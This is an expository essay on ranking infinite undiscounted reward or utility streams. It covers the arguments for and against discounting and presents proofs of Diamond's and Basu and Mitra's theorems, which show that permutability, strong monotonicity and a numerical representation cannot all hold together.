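# Undiscounted Reward Streams: Why Permutability, Strict Monotonicity and a Numerical Scale Cannot Be Combined

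## Reward streams and the conditions a preference may satisfy

A reward stream is an infinite list of numbers, one for each period. Someone who does not discount counts a unit of reward the same in every period, and needs a way to tell which of two streams is better. Three conditions on this comparison seem hard to reject: swapping two rewards in a stream makes it neither better nor worse, raising one reward while lowering none makes it better, and each stream can be assigned a real number that is higher for better streams and equal for equally good ones. In 2003 the economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no ranking of infinite streams meets all three.

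A reward stream is an infinite sequence u = (u₁, u₂, u₃, …). Decision theorists usually take the entries as payoffs to one long-lived agent. Welfare economists take uₜ as the well-being of generation t and call the sequence a utility stream. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) points out that a perfectly patient agent, who does not care in what order a finite number of payoffs arrive, satisfies formally the same condition as a planner who treats all generations equally. The theorems therefore hold under both readings, though the reasons for accepting the conditions may differ.

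### The case against discounting

When a reward stream represents successive generations, the case against discounting is moral. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that the date at which people live has no bearing on what their happiness is worth. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey brought this idea into economics in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), where he tried to work out how much of its income a nation should save. He assumed from the start that later enjoyments count as much as earlier ones, and wrote that discounting them is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination".

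Even low discount rates matter over many periods. Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, notes that a rate of 1 per cent a period shrinks the utility of people a hundred periods away to about 37 per cent of its value. According to Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, a dollar put aside today must yield about 16 dollars after 200 periods to be better than a dollar spent now if the discount rate is 1.4 per cent, and about 206 dollars if the rate is 2.7 per cent.

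Ramsey himself used a discount rate in the second part of the same paper. Lauwers attributes this to a technical difficulty. When the largest attainable total is infinite, many plans may attain it, and undiscounted addition does not single one out. This explanation may be too simple, because Ramsey introduces the discount rate as one more variant of his problem, next to the case of a person with a finite life, and he already had a way to handle the infinite total. His earlier talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society, also fits poorly with the 1928 paper. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao, whose suggestion appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023), thinks that Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and writing about the public one in the paper. If Akao is right, Ramsey objected to discounting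 the welfare of later generations but not to a person discounting their own future.

Without discounting, earlier generations may have to make large sacrifices for later ones. Under Ramsey's rule, a family with 500 pounds a year would save about 300, and Ramsey conceded that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. Kenneth Arrow made a similar argument in 1999, which Lauwers retells. If an investment by the first generation brings benefits for ever, the undiscounted gain outweighs any finite loss, and the best plan comes close to sacrificing that generation. Arrow found this morally unacceptable. Lauwers replies that the argument assumes well-being never falls, and that discounting looks much worse if decline follows growth. The theorems do not depend on who is right, since they concern what follows once somebody has decided not to discount.

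### How decisions produce streams

For a single agent, reward streams often come from a Markov decision process. At each date t = 1, 2, 3, …, the system is in one of several states, and the agent sees the state and picks an action. The state and action together determine the reward for that date and the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the system reached its current state.

A policy is a sequence (f₁, f₂, f₃, …) in which each fₜ assigns an action to each state at date t. A stationary policy uses the same assignment f at every date, so the agent's choice depends only on the state. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, gives the formula that turns a policy into a stream (u₁, u₂, u₃, …). Let Q(f) be the matrix of transition probabilities under f, and r(f) the column of rewards, one for each state. Then u₁ is the starting state's entry in r(f₁),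 and for t ≥ 2, uₜ is the starting state's entry in Q(f₁) · … · Q(fₜ₋₁) · r(fₜ).

For example, suppose a machine is either working or broken. A working machine earns 2 and breaks before the next period with probability 1/2. If it is broken, the owner can pay 1 to have it working next period, or leave it broken and earn 0. If the machine starts out working and the owner follows the stationary policy "always repair", the probability that it works in each period is 1, 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, …, which converges to 2/3. The expected reward is twice that probability minus the probability that the machine is broken. This gives the stream (2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875, …), which converges to 1, so its total is infinite. The policy "never repair" gives (2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, …), whose total is 4. Jonsson describes infinite totals as typical when the discount factor is 1.

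The entries in a stream are expected rewards, so the framework cannot represent risk aversion. An agent who judges by expected rewards and prefers more to less must prefer an even chance of 1 or 4, which averages 2.5, to a certain 2. Jonsson acknowledges that the framework does not suit risk-averse agents.

### The conditions

A preference is a relation "at least as good as" between reward streams. It is a *preorder* if every stream is at least as good as itself and the relation is transitive, meaning that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. Two streams are equally good when the relation holds in both directions, and one is strictly better when it holds in only one direction. One simple preorder ranks u at least as good as v exactly when each reward in u is at least as large as the reward in the same position in v. Under this preorder,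 (2, 2, 0, 0, …) is strictly better than (2, 1, 0, 0, …), while (1, 0, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, …) are not ranked against each other.

A preorder is *complete* if it ranks every pair of streams. A complete preorder can still be unreasonable. For example, ranking streams by their first reward alone is complete, but it places (5, 0, 0, …) above (4, 9, 9, …).

Under *strong monotonicity*, a stream is strictly better than another if no reward is lower and at least one is higher. So (2, 1, 1, 1, …) must rank above (1, 1, 1, 1, …), although they differ in only one period out of infinitely many. Ranking streams by their smallest reward violates this condition, because the smallest reward is 1 in both. Welfare economists call the condition strong Pareto. Lauwers considers it very demanding for infinite streams, because an improvement in a single period must always make the stream strictly better.

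*Finite permutability* (called finite anonymity in welfare economics) means that swapping any two entries leaves a stream equally good, as with (3, 1, 0, 0, …) and (1, 3, 0, 0, …). Repeated swaps extend this to every rearrangement of finitely many entries. For instance, swapping the first and third entries of (1, 2, 3, 0, …) and then the second and third gives (3, 1, 2, 0, …). *Full permutability* covers all rearrangements, including those that move infinitely many entries. It makes (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) equally good, although no finite number of swaps turns one into the other.

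A *numerical representation* is a function W that gives each stream a real number, with W(u) at least W(v) exactly when u is at least as good as v. For bounded streams, the discounted total u₁ + u₂/2 + u₃/4 + … is such a function for the ranking it induces. It gives (0, 3, 0, 0, …) a score of 1.5 and (1, 0, 0, 0, …) a 1. Any ranking with a numerical representation is complete, since one can always compare two real numbers. But some complete rankings have no numerical representation, and Basu and Mitra's theorem concerns such rankings.

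*Stationarity*, which the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed in 1960, requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are delayed by one period and given the same first reward. If (2, 0, 0, …) beats (1, 0, 0, …), for example, then (5, 2, 0, 0, …) must beat (5, 1, 0, 0, …). Jonsson's counterexample is a rule that compares running totals at even dates only. At even dates (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) have the same total, so the rule counts them as equally good. With a 0 in front of each, the stream that began with 1 leads by 1 at every even date, so the rule ranks it strictly better.

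*Translation invariance* means that adding the same stream to both sides does not change the ranking. Ranking by plain totals satisfies this condition. For example, (3, 0, 0, …) ranks above (1, 1, 0, …) by 3 to 2, and still ranks above it by 5 to 4 after (0, 2, 0, …) is added to both. Jonsson gives the example of a rule that violates the condition because it cubes each reward before adding. Under this rule, (3, 0, 0, …) ranks above (2, 2, 0, …) by 27 to 16, but after 1 is added to the second period of both, (3, 1, 0, …) ranks below (2, 3, 0, …) by 28 to 35. In the generational reading, translation invariance means that the ranking does not depend on where each generation's utility scale has its zero.

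### Swaps and the discount factor

If streams are ranked by present value, indifference to swapping the rewards at two dates means not discounting. With discount factor β, a reward of x at date t has present value βᵗx. If a stream has a at date s and b at date t, swapping them changes its present value by (b − a)(βˢ − βᵗ). For β above 0 and at most 1, this is zero for all values of a and b only if β = 1. At β = 0.9, for example, (3, 1, 0, 0, …) is worth 3.51 and (1, 3, 0, 0, …) is worth 3.33. At β = 1, both are worth 4.

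The swap condition still makes sense when the totals are infinite, because it compares two streams that differ in two entries, whatever the rest adds up to. Jonsson uses it as the formal statement that the discount factor is 1. However, it is weaker than requiring streams to be ranked by their totals. The rule with cubes is also indifferent to swaps, but it ranks (3, 0, 0, …) and (2, 2, 0, …) differently from plain totals.

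### Why the infinite horizon makes the difference

When there are only n periods, all the conditions can hold together. The plain sum u₁ + … + uₙ is a number, so it ranks every pair of streams and provides the scale. It rises whenever one reward rises and none falls, and it does not depend on order. Adding the same list to two streams changes both sums by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The same is true of putting a common reward at the start of both, which lengthens the lists to n + 1 entries. Finite and full permutability coincide because there are only finitely many entries to move. With three periods, (3, 1, 0) ranks above (1, 2, 0) because their sums are 4 and 3. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, accordingly attributes the problem to the infinite horizon.

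With infinitely many periods, the sum of the rewards usually has no finite value. The totals of (1, 1, 1, …) and (2, 2, 2, …) both grow without limit, and the running total of (1, −1, 1, −1, …) alternates between 1 and 0. Assigning a score of infinity to every stream whose total grows without limit would violate strong monotonicity, because (2, 1, 1, …) would tie with (1, 1, 1, …). A discount factor below 1 gives every bounded stream a finite total, which is surely a good part of its appeal.

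Ramsey assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he named Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. In discrete periods with Bliss at 8, (5, 6, 7, 8, 8, …) falls short by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, while (4, 7, 8, 8, 8, …) falls short by 4 + 1 = 5 and is therefore better. This method works for streams that reach Bliss or approach it fast enough. It cannot rank (7, 7, 7, …) against (6, 6, 6, …), because both shortfalls are infinite, even though the first stream is higher in every period.

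### The Suppes-Sen grading principle

The Suppes-Sen grading principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, compares some reward streams without an infinite sum. It counts u as at least as good as v if some finite rearrangement of u gives at least as much reward as v at every step.

The streams (3, 1, 0, 0, …) and (1, 2, 0, 0, …) are each higher in one of the first two periods. Swapping the 3 and the 1 in the first stream gives (1, 3, 0, 0, …), which is higher than (1, 2, 0, 0, …) in the second period and equal to it in every other. No reordering of (1, 2, 0, 0, …) makes it at least as high as (3, 1, 0, 0, …) in every period, because it has no entry as large as 3. So (3, 1, 0, 0, …) is strictly better.

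This relation is a preorder and satisfies finite permutability, as one can check by carrying out one rearrangement after another. It also satisfies strong monotonicity. Suppose u is nowhere below v and higher somewhere. The two would be equally good only if some finite rearrangement of v were also nowhere below u. A finite rearrangement leaves everything after some date T where it was, so u and v would have to agree after T, and u would have the larger sum up to T. But rearranging v does not change its sum up to T, so the rearranged v would be below u somewhere, which is a contradiction. Hence u is strictly better than v.

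The Suppes-Sen principle is also the weakest preorder that satisfies strong monotonicity and finite permutability, meaning that every other such preorder contains its rankings. Suppose a finite rearrangement of u is nowhere below v. By finite permutability, u is exactly as good as the rearranged stream, which is either identical to v or, by strong monotonicity, strictly better than v. By transitivity, u is then either exactly as good as v or strictly better. Anyone who accepts strong monotonicity and finite permutability is therefore committed to every Suppes-Sen ranking. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) uses the word "core" for preference relations with which any acceptable ranking must be compatible, and the Suppes-Sen principle has that role here.

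The commitment is enough to rule out some paths. In *Justifying Sustainability*, Asheim, Buchholz and Tungodden (1999) found that, in economies that are productive in a certain sense, the paths that the principle ranks below no other feasible path are exactly the efficient paths along which utility never falls. Suppose a society could have (3, 1, 1, 1, …), or could live on 1 in the first period and invest the difference to get (1, 3.2, 1, 1, …). Swapping the first two entries of the investment path gives (3.2, 1, 1, 1, …), which is higher than the declining path in the first period and equal to it afterwards. The principle therefore ranks the investment path higher without comparing one generation's gain with another's loss.

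Still, the principle leaves many pairs of streams unranked. It does not rank (3, 0, 0, …) against (1, 1, 0, …), since the 3 can be matched with only one of the 1s. It also lacks translation invariance. Adding 2 to the second period of both streams in the worked example gives (3, 3, 0, 0, …) and (1, 4, 0, 0, …), which the principle does not rank because the first has no entry as large as 4 and the second has only one entry as large as 3.

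Zame shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the principle leaves almost every pair of streams unranked. If all the entries of two streams u and v are drawn independently and uniformly at random, u is at least as high as v in any one period with probability 1/2. The probability that this holds in ten given periods is 1/1024, and the probability that it holds in every period is 0. It is still 0 after any given rearrangement of finitely many entries, and there are only countably many such rearrangements, so the probability that any of them succeeds is also 0.

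Strong monotonicity and finite permutability are thus consistent with each other, but they leave many pairs of reward streams unranked. The average reward, overtaking and average overtaking criteria are attempts to rank more of these pairs, although the average reward criterion gives up strong monotonicity. Svensson showed that an order can rank every pair while satisfying both conditions. However, no such order can be represented by a numerical scale.

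## Diamond's theorem: no continuous ranking function

Economists encountered the problem with numerical scales when they required continuity, meaning that streams that barely differ get scores that barely differ. In 1960, Tjalling Koopmans found that a few axioms, including continuity, force an agent to discount. In 1965, Peter Diamond published a proof that continuity, strong monotonicity and finite permutability are inconsistent even without Koopmans's other axioms.

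### How Koopmans derived impatience

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote about a preference for satisfactions sooner rather than later. Koopmans (1960) showed in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* that simple postulates about an infinite future imply such a preference, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes.

Koopmans's 1972 version, which Lauwers restates, has five postulates for a complete preorder of bounded streams. Continuity means that a change that is small in every period cannot move a stream far in the ranking. Sensitivity requires that changing only the first reward affects the ranking in at least one case. Under weak monotonicity, a stream that is nowhere lower than another is at least as good. Stationarity means that delaying streams equally leaves their ranking unchanged. Under independence, the ranking of first rewards, of the first two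 rewards, or of everything after the first does not depend on the rewards in other periods. Koopmans did not think independence was realistic and adopted it to make the problem easier.

Any preorder that meets all five conditions ranks streams by (1 − β)(g(u₁) + βg(u₂) + β²g(u₃) + …), where g is a continuous function that never decreases and β lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Roughly, independence makes the score a sum with one term for each period, and stationarity makes each period's weight the same multiple β of the weight before it. Continuity then rules out β = 1, even though none of the postulates mentions impatience. Suppose an agent ranks streams by their undiscounted totals. A stream with 1/n in each of the first 2n periods and 0 afterwards has a total of 2, so it ranks above (1, 0, 0, …), which has a total of 1. As n grows, every entry of the first stream shrinks towards 0, so by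 continuity (0, 0, 0, …) must be at least as good as (1, 0, 0, …). This contradicts the ranking by totals, which puts (0, 0, 0, …) lower. With β = 0.9, this contradiction doesn't arise, because the discounted total of the first stream is less than 10/n and so is below 1 for n ≥ 10.

Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, but he set it aside because of the mathematics. Discounting denies distant generations permanently higher consumption, which he called "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin" in his 1975 Nobel lecture.

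An example from Lauwers makes this result look more regrettable. Under a sustainable plan, every generation cuts a forest at a rate it can survive and gets a reward of 0.25. Under a second plan, the first n generations get 0.1 each, the next n cut at full capacity and get 1 each, and all later generations get 0. If β = 0.98, n = 40 and g leaves rewards unchanged, the second plan scores about 0.30 and the sustainable plan scores 0.25. A discounting planner therefore destroys the forest within 80 generations.

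### The theorem and its proof

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, gave a theorem that does not rely on Koopmans's stronger axioms, such as independence and stationarity. He credited the theorem to the economist Menahem Yaari.

In this theorem, the distance between two streams is the largest difference between them in any one period or, if there is no largest difference, the smallest number that no difference exceeds (the supremum). Adding 0.01 to every reward moves a stream by 0.01, although the additions sum to infinity. A function W is continuous if W(wₖ) approaches W(v) whenever the distance between the streams wₖ and v shrinks to 0.

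No function W on streams with rewards between 0 and 1 is strongly monotone, finitely permutable and continuous in this distance. Lauwers states the theorem for complete preorders rather than functions. The two forms are equivalent because every continuous, strongly monotone complete preorder has a continuous numerical representation.

For the proof, build a stream u out of blocks. The first block runs from 0 to 1 in one step, the next in steps of 1/2, the next in steps of 1/4, and so on:

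u = (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 0, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, …).

Let v be the same stream with its first entry raised from 0 to 1. By strong monotonicity, W(v) is greater than W(u).

Now take any k ≥ 1 and consider the block with steps of 1/2ᵏ. Move the 1 at the end of this block to period 1. Keep the block's opening 0 in place and shift its other entries one place later. Put the 0 from period 1 in the gap this leaves after the opening 0. Call the result wₖ. It is u with finitely many rewards rearranged.

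In period 1, wₖ and v are both 1. Within the block, v takes the values 0, 1/2ᵏ, 2/2ᵏ, …, 1, while wₖ takes the values 0, 0, 1/2ᵏ, …, 1 − 1/2ᵏ. They are equal in the first period of the block and differ by 1/2ᵏ in the rest of it. Outside the block they are identical, so the distance between them is 1/2ᵏ.

For k = 2, the block occupies periods 6 to 10:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
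|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| w₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

Four swaps turn u into w₂ by exchanging the entry in period 1 with those in periods 7, 8, 9 and 10, in that order. Each swap raises the first reward by 1/4 and lowers one later reward by 1/4. The first reward therefore rises from 0 to 1, and w₂ differs from v by at most 1/4 in every period.

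Finite permutability implies that W(wₖ) = W(u) for every k. The distance between wₖ and v shrinks to 0, so by continuity W(wₖ) approaches W(v). Since W(wₖ) always equals W(u), it follows that W(v) = W(u), which contradicts strong monotonicity.

The theorem also holds for incomplete rankings, as *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024) states. The last step of the proof only requires that if every wₖ is at most as good as u, then so is their limit, and this condition makes sense for any preorder. Even the Suppes-Sen principle violates continuity here, because it ranks every wₖ as equal to u but their limit v as strictly better.

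Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel proved in 2003 that the conflict remains even under a weaker monotonicity condition, which requires a stream to be strictly better only when it is higher in every period. Both Lauwers and Estevan et al. report this result.

### What other distances change

A natural reply is that the problem lies with continuity. Strong monotonicity and finite permutability are views about what makes a stream better, whereas continuity looks like a technical convenience. Lauwers calls it "manipulable" because its content depends on which streams count as close. For instance, if any two different streams are at distance 1, no stream has close neighbours, so every ranking is continuous.

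Diamond also considered the product topology, in which streams converge if they converge in each period separately. The conflict is worse there, because finite permutability and continuity force W to give every stream the same score, even without monotonicity. The streams (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), (0, 0, 1, …), … are equally good by finite permutability, and in each fixed period their entries are eventually 0. So they converge to (0, 0, 0, …), and by continuity (1, 0, 0, …) has the same score as (0, 0, 0, …). One can move any finite number of rewards to later and later periods in the same way, so every stream with finitely many non-zero rewards also has this score. Any stream is the limit of such streams, since one can cut it off after 1, 2, 3, … periods and fill the rest with zeros, so by continuity it has this score too.

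Shinotsuka, in *Equity, continuity, and myopia* (1998), proved a similar result for the Mackey topology, which economists often use for infinite horizons. The only strict preference that is both equitable and continuous in this topology is the trivial one, under which no stream is better than any other. The argument with vanishing rewards explains why, because streams within a common bound also converge in the Mackey topology if they converge in each period. Shinotsuka compared his theorem with an earlier one by the economist Donald Campbell, who studied equity and continuity together in *Impossibility theorems and infinite horizon planning* (1985).

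These results are less damaging to equal treatment than they sound, because requiring continuity in either topology already favors early periods over late ones. *Future-blindness and the product topology* (2026) defines a preference as eventually blind if changes beyond some finite horizon no longer affect its strict rankings. The product topology is the finest locally convex topology (a family that includes most topologies in common use) under which every continuous preference is eventually blind. Donald Brown and Lucinda Lewis had earlier linked the Mackey topology to a form of myopia. Requiring continuity in either topology therefore means accepting some neglect of the distant future, so the failure of finite permutability is unsurprising.

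Lauwers (1997), in *Continuity and equity with infinite horizons*, argues that infinite streams have no natural topology and that different aims favour different ones. If the aim is equity, he thinks the distance to consider is the largest difference between two streams in any period. This distance at least gives no period special weight, since rearranging both streams in the same way leaves it unchanged.

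The sum of the differences over all periods also has this property. Svensson showed that a complete ranking can satisfy strong monotonicity and finite permutability, and then found one that is also continuous if distance is this sum, capped at 1. Diamond's proof fails with this distance because wₖ differs from v by 1/2ᵏ in 2ᵏ periods. The differences always add up to 1, so the streams wₖ never get closer to v.

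Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra turned this observation into a test, which Estevan and colleagues describe. If streams of non-negative rewards that add up to 1 can come arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, …) in a given distance, then no preorder with strong monotonicity and finite permutability is continuous in that distance. The test covers a class of distances that includes the usual ones. For example, a stream with 1/n in each of the first n periods and 0 afterwards is 1/n away from zero by the largest difference and 1/√n away by the root of the summed squares. Both values approach 0 as n grows, so no such preorder is continuous in either distance. By the plain sum, the stream stays at distance 1. Within the class, Svensson's distance is the coarsest that allows such a preorder to be continuous, meaning that it makes continuity as demanding as possible without a contradiction.

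A ranking can pass the test and still be discontinuous. Estevan and colleagues give a rule that prefers the stream with fewer rewards below 1/2 and uses the Suppes-Sen principle to break ties. The rule is strongly monotone and finitely permutable. It ranks (0.4999, 0.4999, 1, 1, …) below (0.5, 0, 1, 1, …), because the first stream has two rewards below 1/2 and the second has one. Adding 0.0001 to each of the first two rewards gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, …), which has none and ranks above (0.5, 0, 1, 1, …). The same jump occurs however close to 1/2 the two rewards start, so the rule is discontinuous in Svensson's distance too.

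Svensson's distance also has a drawback. Adding a thousandth to every reward moves a stream by a distance of 1, the same as adding ten to each. A ranking can therefore change sharply when every reward changes slightly and still count as continuous, which is surely why Lauwers describes this continuity requirement as very weak.

### One-sided continuity

Continuity combines upper and lower semi-continuity, and either one is enough for a contradiction. The proof above used the lower half, and a similar argument works for the upper. *Upper semi-continuity* means that if v is strictly better than u, it is also strictly better than every stream close enough to u. Moving the first 1 of v into a late block, and that block's opening 0 to the front, gives a rearrangement of v that is close to u. For k = 2 this is (0, 1, 0, 1/2, 1, 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, 1, …), which is within 1/4 of u. Such rearrangements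 approach u, so upper semi-continuity requires v to be strictly better than some rearrangement of itself, which contradicts permutability.

Hara, Shinotsuka and colleagues (2006), in *On the Possibility of Continuous, Paretian and Egalitarian Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, assume upper semi-continuity and replace finite permutability with conditions that favour equality. Finite permutability alone does not favour equality, since a ranking by totals is indifferent between (4, 0, 0, …) and (2, 2, 0, …). Under one of their conditions, replacing a stream's first n rewards with their average never makes the stream strictly worse. They also weaken monotonicity, requiring a stream to be strictly better only when its reward is higher in every period.

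The stream (1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) is higher than (0, 0, 0, …) in every period and therefore strictly better. Averaging its first 10 rewards makes each of them about 0.2, and averaging the first 100 makes each about 0.02. As the number n of averaged rewards grows, the averaged streams approach (0, 0, 0, …), so by upper semi-continuity the original is strictly better than they are once n is large enough. This contradicts the equality condition. The proof does not use completeness or even transitivity. If the condition covers only transfers between two periods, a similar proof works, but it also assumes that strict preferences never form a cycle.

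Hara and colleagues also address the complaint about the choice of distance. For complete preorders, they require continuity only when all rewards of a stream rise or fall by the same amount. If u is strictly better than v, it must remain strictly better after every reward in v rises by some small enough common amount. Together with their weak monotonicity, this implies upper semi-continuity when distance is measured by the largest difference in rewards, because any stream within 0.01 of v lies below the stream formed by adding 0.011 to every reward in v. Their impossibility result extends to upper semi-continuity in every topology in which adding streams and multiplying them by numbers are continuous. Svensson's distance does not give such a topology, since (δ, δ, δ, …) stays at distance 1 from zero however small δ is.

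The theorem can apply even to a ranking with no explicit continuity condition. Welfare economists often want a concave scoring function, one that gives the average of two streams at least the average of their scores. Hara and colleagues show that concavity implies the continuity they need, so no concave function can represent a complete ranking that meets their monotonicity and equality conditions.

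### Continuity from monotonicity

Basu and Mitra's second theorem of 2003 goes further for finitely permutable rankings. It shows that no function W satisfies both finite permutability and Dominance, an axiom weaker than strong monotonicity. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 but does not assume continuity or concavity. Dominance requires the score to rise if one reward rises and all others stay the same, and not to fall if every reward rises. For example, strong monotonicity ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 0, 0, …), but Dominance does not directly compare them.

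Diamond's streams are enough to prove it. For each number a from 0 to 1/2, form v(a) by halving every entry of v and then adding a to each, which keeps all entries between 0 and 1. Define u(a) from u in the same way. As a increases, every reward in v(a) rises, so W(v(a)) never falls, by the second part of Dominance. Since v(a) and u(a) differ only in their first reward, W(v(a)) is greater than W(u(a)), by the first part.

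For any b smaller than a, v(b) is lower than v(a) by a − b in every period. Halving the streams halves the gaps in Diamond's construction, so some finite rearrangement of u(a) lies within 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ of v(a). If k is large enough that 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ is less than a − b, the rearranged stream is higher than v(b) in every period. For a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, k = 3 is large enough, since 1/16 is less than 0.1. By Dominance, W(v(b)) is at most the score of the rearranged stream, which equals W(u(a)) by finite permutability.

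So W(v(b)) is at most W(u(a)) for every b below a, however close, while W(v(a)) is greater than W(u(a)). The score of v(a), as a function of a, therefore jumps at every a above 0. But a function of one variable that never falls has at most countably many jumps, because each jump skips a range of values, the ranges do not overlap, and each contains a rational number. The function must therefore be continuous at all but countably many of the uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1/2, and continuity at one of them is enough for Diamond's argument.

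The proof needs a continuous range of reward levels because it shifts whole streams up and down by arbitrarily small amounts. Such shifts are impossible if each reward is either 0 or 1, a case that Basu and Mitra's first theorem covers under strong monotonicity.

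## Basu and Mitra's theorem: no ranking function at all

Basu and Mitra's first theorem of 2003 shows that if a reward can take at least two values, no real-valued function W on reward streams satisfies both strong monotonicity and finite permutability. The theorem does not assume continuity, so it holds however the distance between streams is measured. Dutta (2007), in *Some Remarks on the Ranking of Infinite Utility Streams*, therefore calls Diamond's continuity axiom superfluous.

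It is enough to prove the theorem for streams of 0s and 1s. If the two values are 3 and 7, the same proof works with 3 in place of 0 and 7 in place of 1. If there are more than two values, a function that met both conditions on all streams would also meet them on the streams that use only two of them.

### The proof

The proof assumes that W exists and derives a contradiction from the fact that the rational numbers are countable. It uses a construction by Wacław Sierpiński. Every rational number strictly between 0 and 1 appears exactly once in the list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, …, which goes through the denominators in order and skips repeats such as 2/4.

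For each real number z strictly between 0 and 1, let a(z) be the stream with a 1 in period n if the nth rational in the list is below z, and a 0 otherwise. Let b(z) be a(z) with its first 0 changed to 1. By strong monotonicity, W(b(z)) is greater than W(a(z)), so each z yields an interval from W(a(z)) to W(b(z)).

The main step is to show that the intervals of two different numbers never overlap. Take z = 0.4 and z = 0.6:

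| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| a(0.4) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b(0.4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a(0.6) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first 0 of a(0.4) is in period 1, which belongs to 1/2. Since 1/2 is below 0.6, a(0.6) also has a 1 there. So a(0.6) is at least as high as b(0.4) in every period, and it is higher in period 7 and in every later period whose rational lies between 0.4 and 0.6. By strong monotonicity, W(a(0.6)) is greater than W(b(0.4)), so the interval of 0.4 ends before the interval of 0.6 begins.

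With z = 0.3 and z = 0.45, strong monotonicity alone does not settle the matter:

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| a(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b(0.3) after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Here b(0.3) is higher than a(0.45) in period 1, because 1/2 is not below 0.45, but lower in period 2, because 1/3 lies between 0.3 and 0.45. Swapping the first two rewards of b(0.3) gives a stream that is never higher than a(0.45) and is lower in period 7. By finite permutability, the swap does not change the score of b(0.3), and by strong monotonicity, the swapped stream scores less than a(0.45). So W(b(0.3)) is again less than W(a(0.45)).

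One of these two arguments works for any pair. Let y be larger than z, and let m be the period in which b(z) has its extra 1. If the mth rational is below y, then a(y) also has a 1 in period m, and strong monotonicity suffices. Otherwise, m is the only period in which b(z) is higher than a(y). Let k be a period whose rational lies between z and y, so that a(y) has a 1 in period k and b(z) has a 0. Swapping the entries of b(z) in periods m and k leaves it no higher than a(y) in any period. Infinitely many other rationals lie between z and y, so a(y) is still higher somewhere after the swap.

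Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, and intervals that do not overlap contain different ones, so each z would have its own rational number. But there are uncountably many values of z and only countably many rational numbers, so W cannot exist.

The proof uses finite permutability only for one swap in the second case. Strong monotonicity ensures that a gain in a single period gives each interval a positive length, and that a gain in infinitely many periods separates the intervals from one another. The last step uses the fact that the number line cannot contain uncountably many non-overlapping intervals of positive length.

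### Any two of the three

Any two of the three conditions can hold together. Without permutability, one can rank streams by a discounted sum. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (2009), Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero use a version that also handles unbounded rewards. This version applies the arctangent, which always rises but never exceeds π/2, to each reward and then halves the weight from one period to the next. Taken from the first period onwards, the sum is finite for every stream and rises whenever one reward rises and none falls.

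The proof breaks down for a discounted sum because the swap now changes the score. With weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, … on streams of 0s and 1s, moving the 1 in b(0.3) from period 1 to period 2 lowers the score by 0.5. As a result, the intervals can overlap: the interval of 0.3 runs from about 0.16 to 1.16, and the interval of 0.45 from about 0.67 to 1.67.

Without strong monotonicity, a constant function satisfies finite permutability because it gives every stream the same score, and all the intervals in the proof shrink to a point. A constant function is useless for making decisions, but scoring each stream by its smallest reward also satisfies finite permutability and at least distinguishes (2, 2, 2, …) from (1, 1, 1, …).

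The Suppes-Sen principle and Svensson's complete rankings satisfy permutability and strict monotonicity without a numerical scale. In any such ranking, b(z) is strictly better than a(z), and a(y) is strictly better than b(z) whenever y is larger than z, so the ranking contains uncountably many separate steps up. Lexicographic rankings, which use a second quantity to break ties in a first, can also have this structure, but the number line cannot reproduce it.

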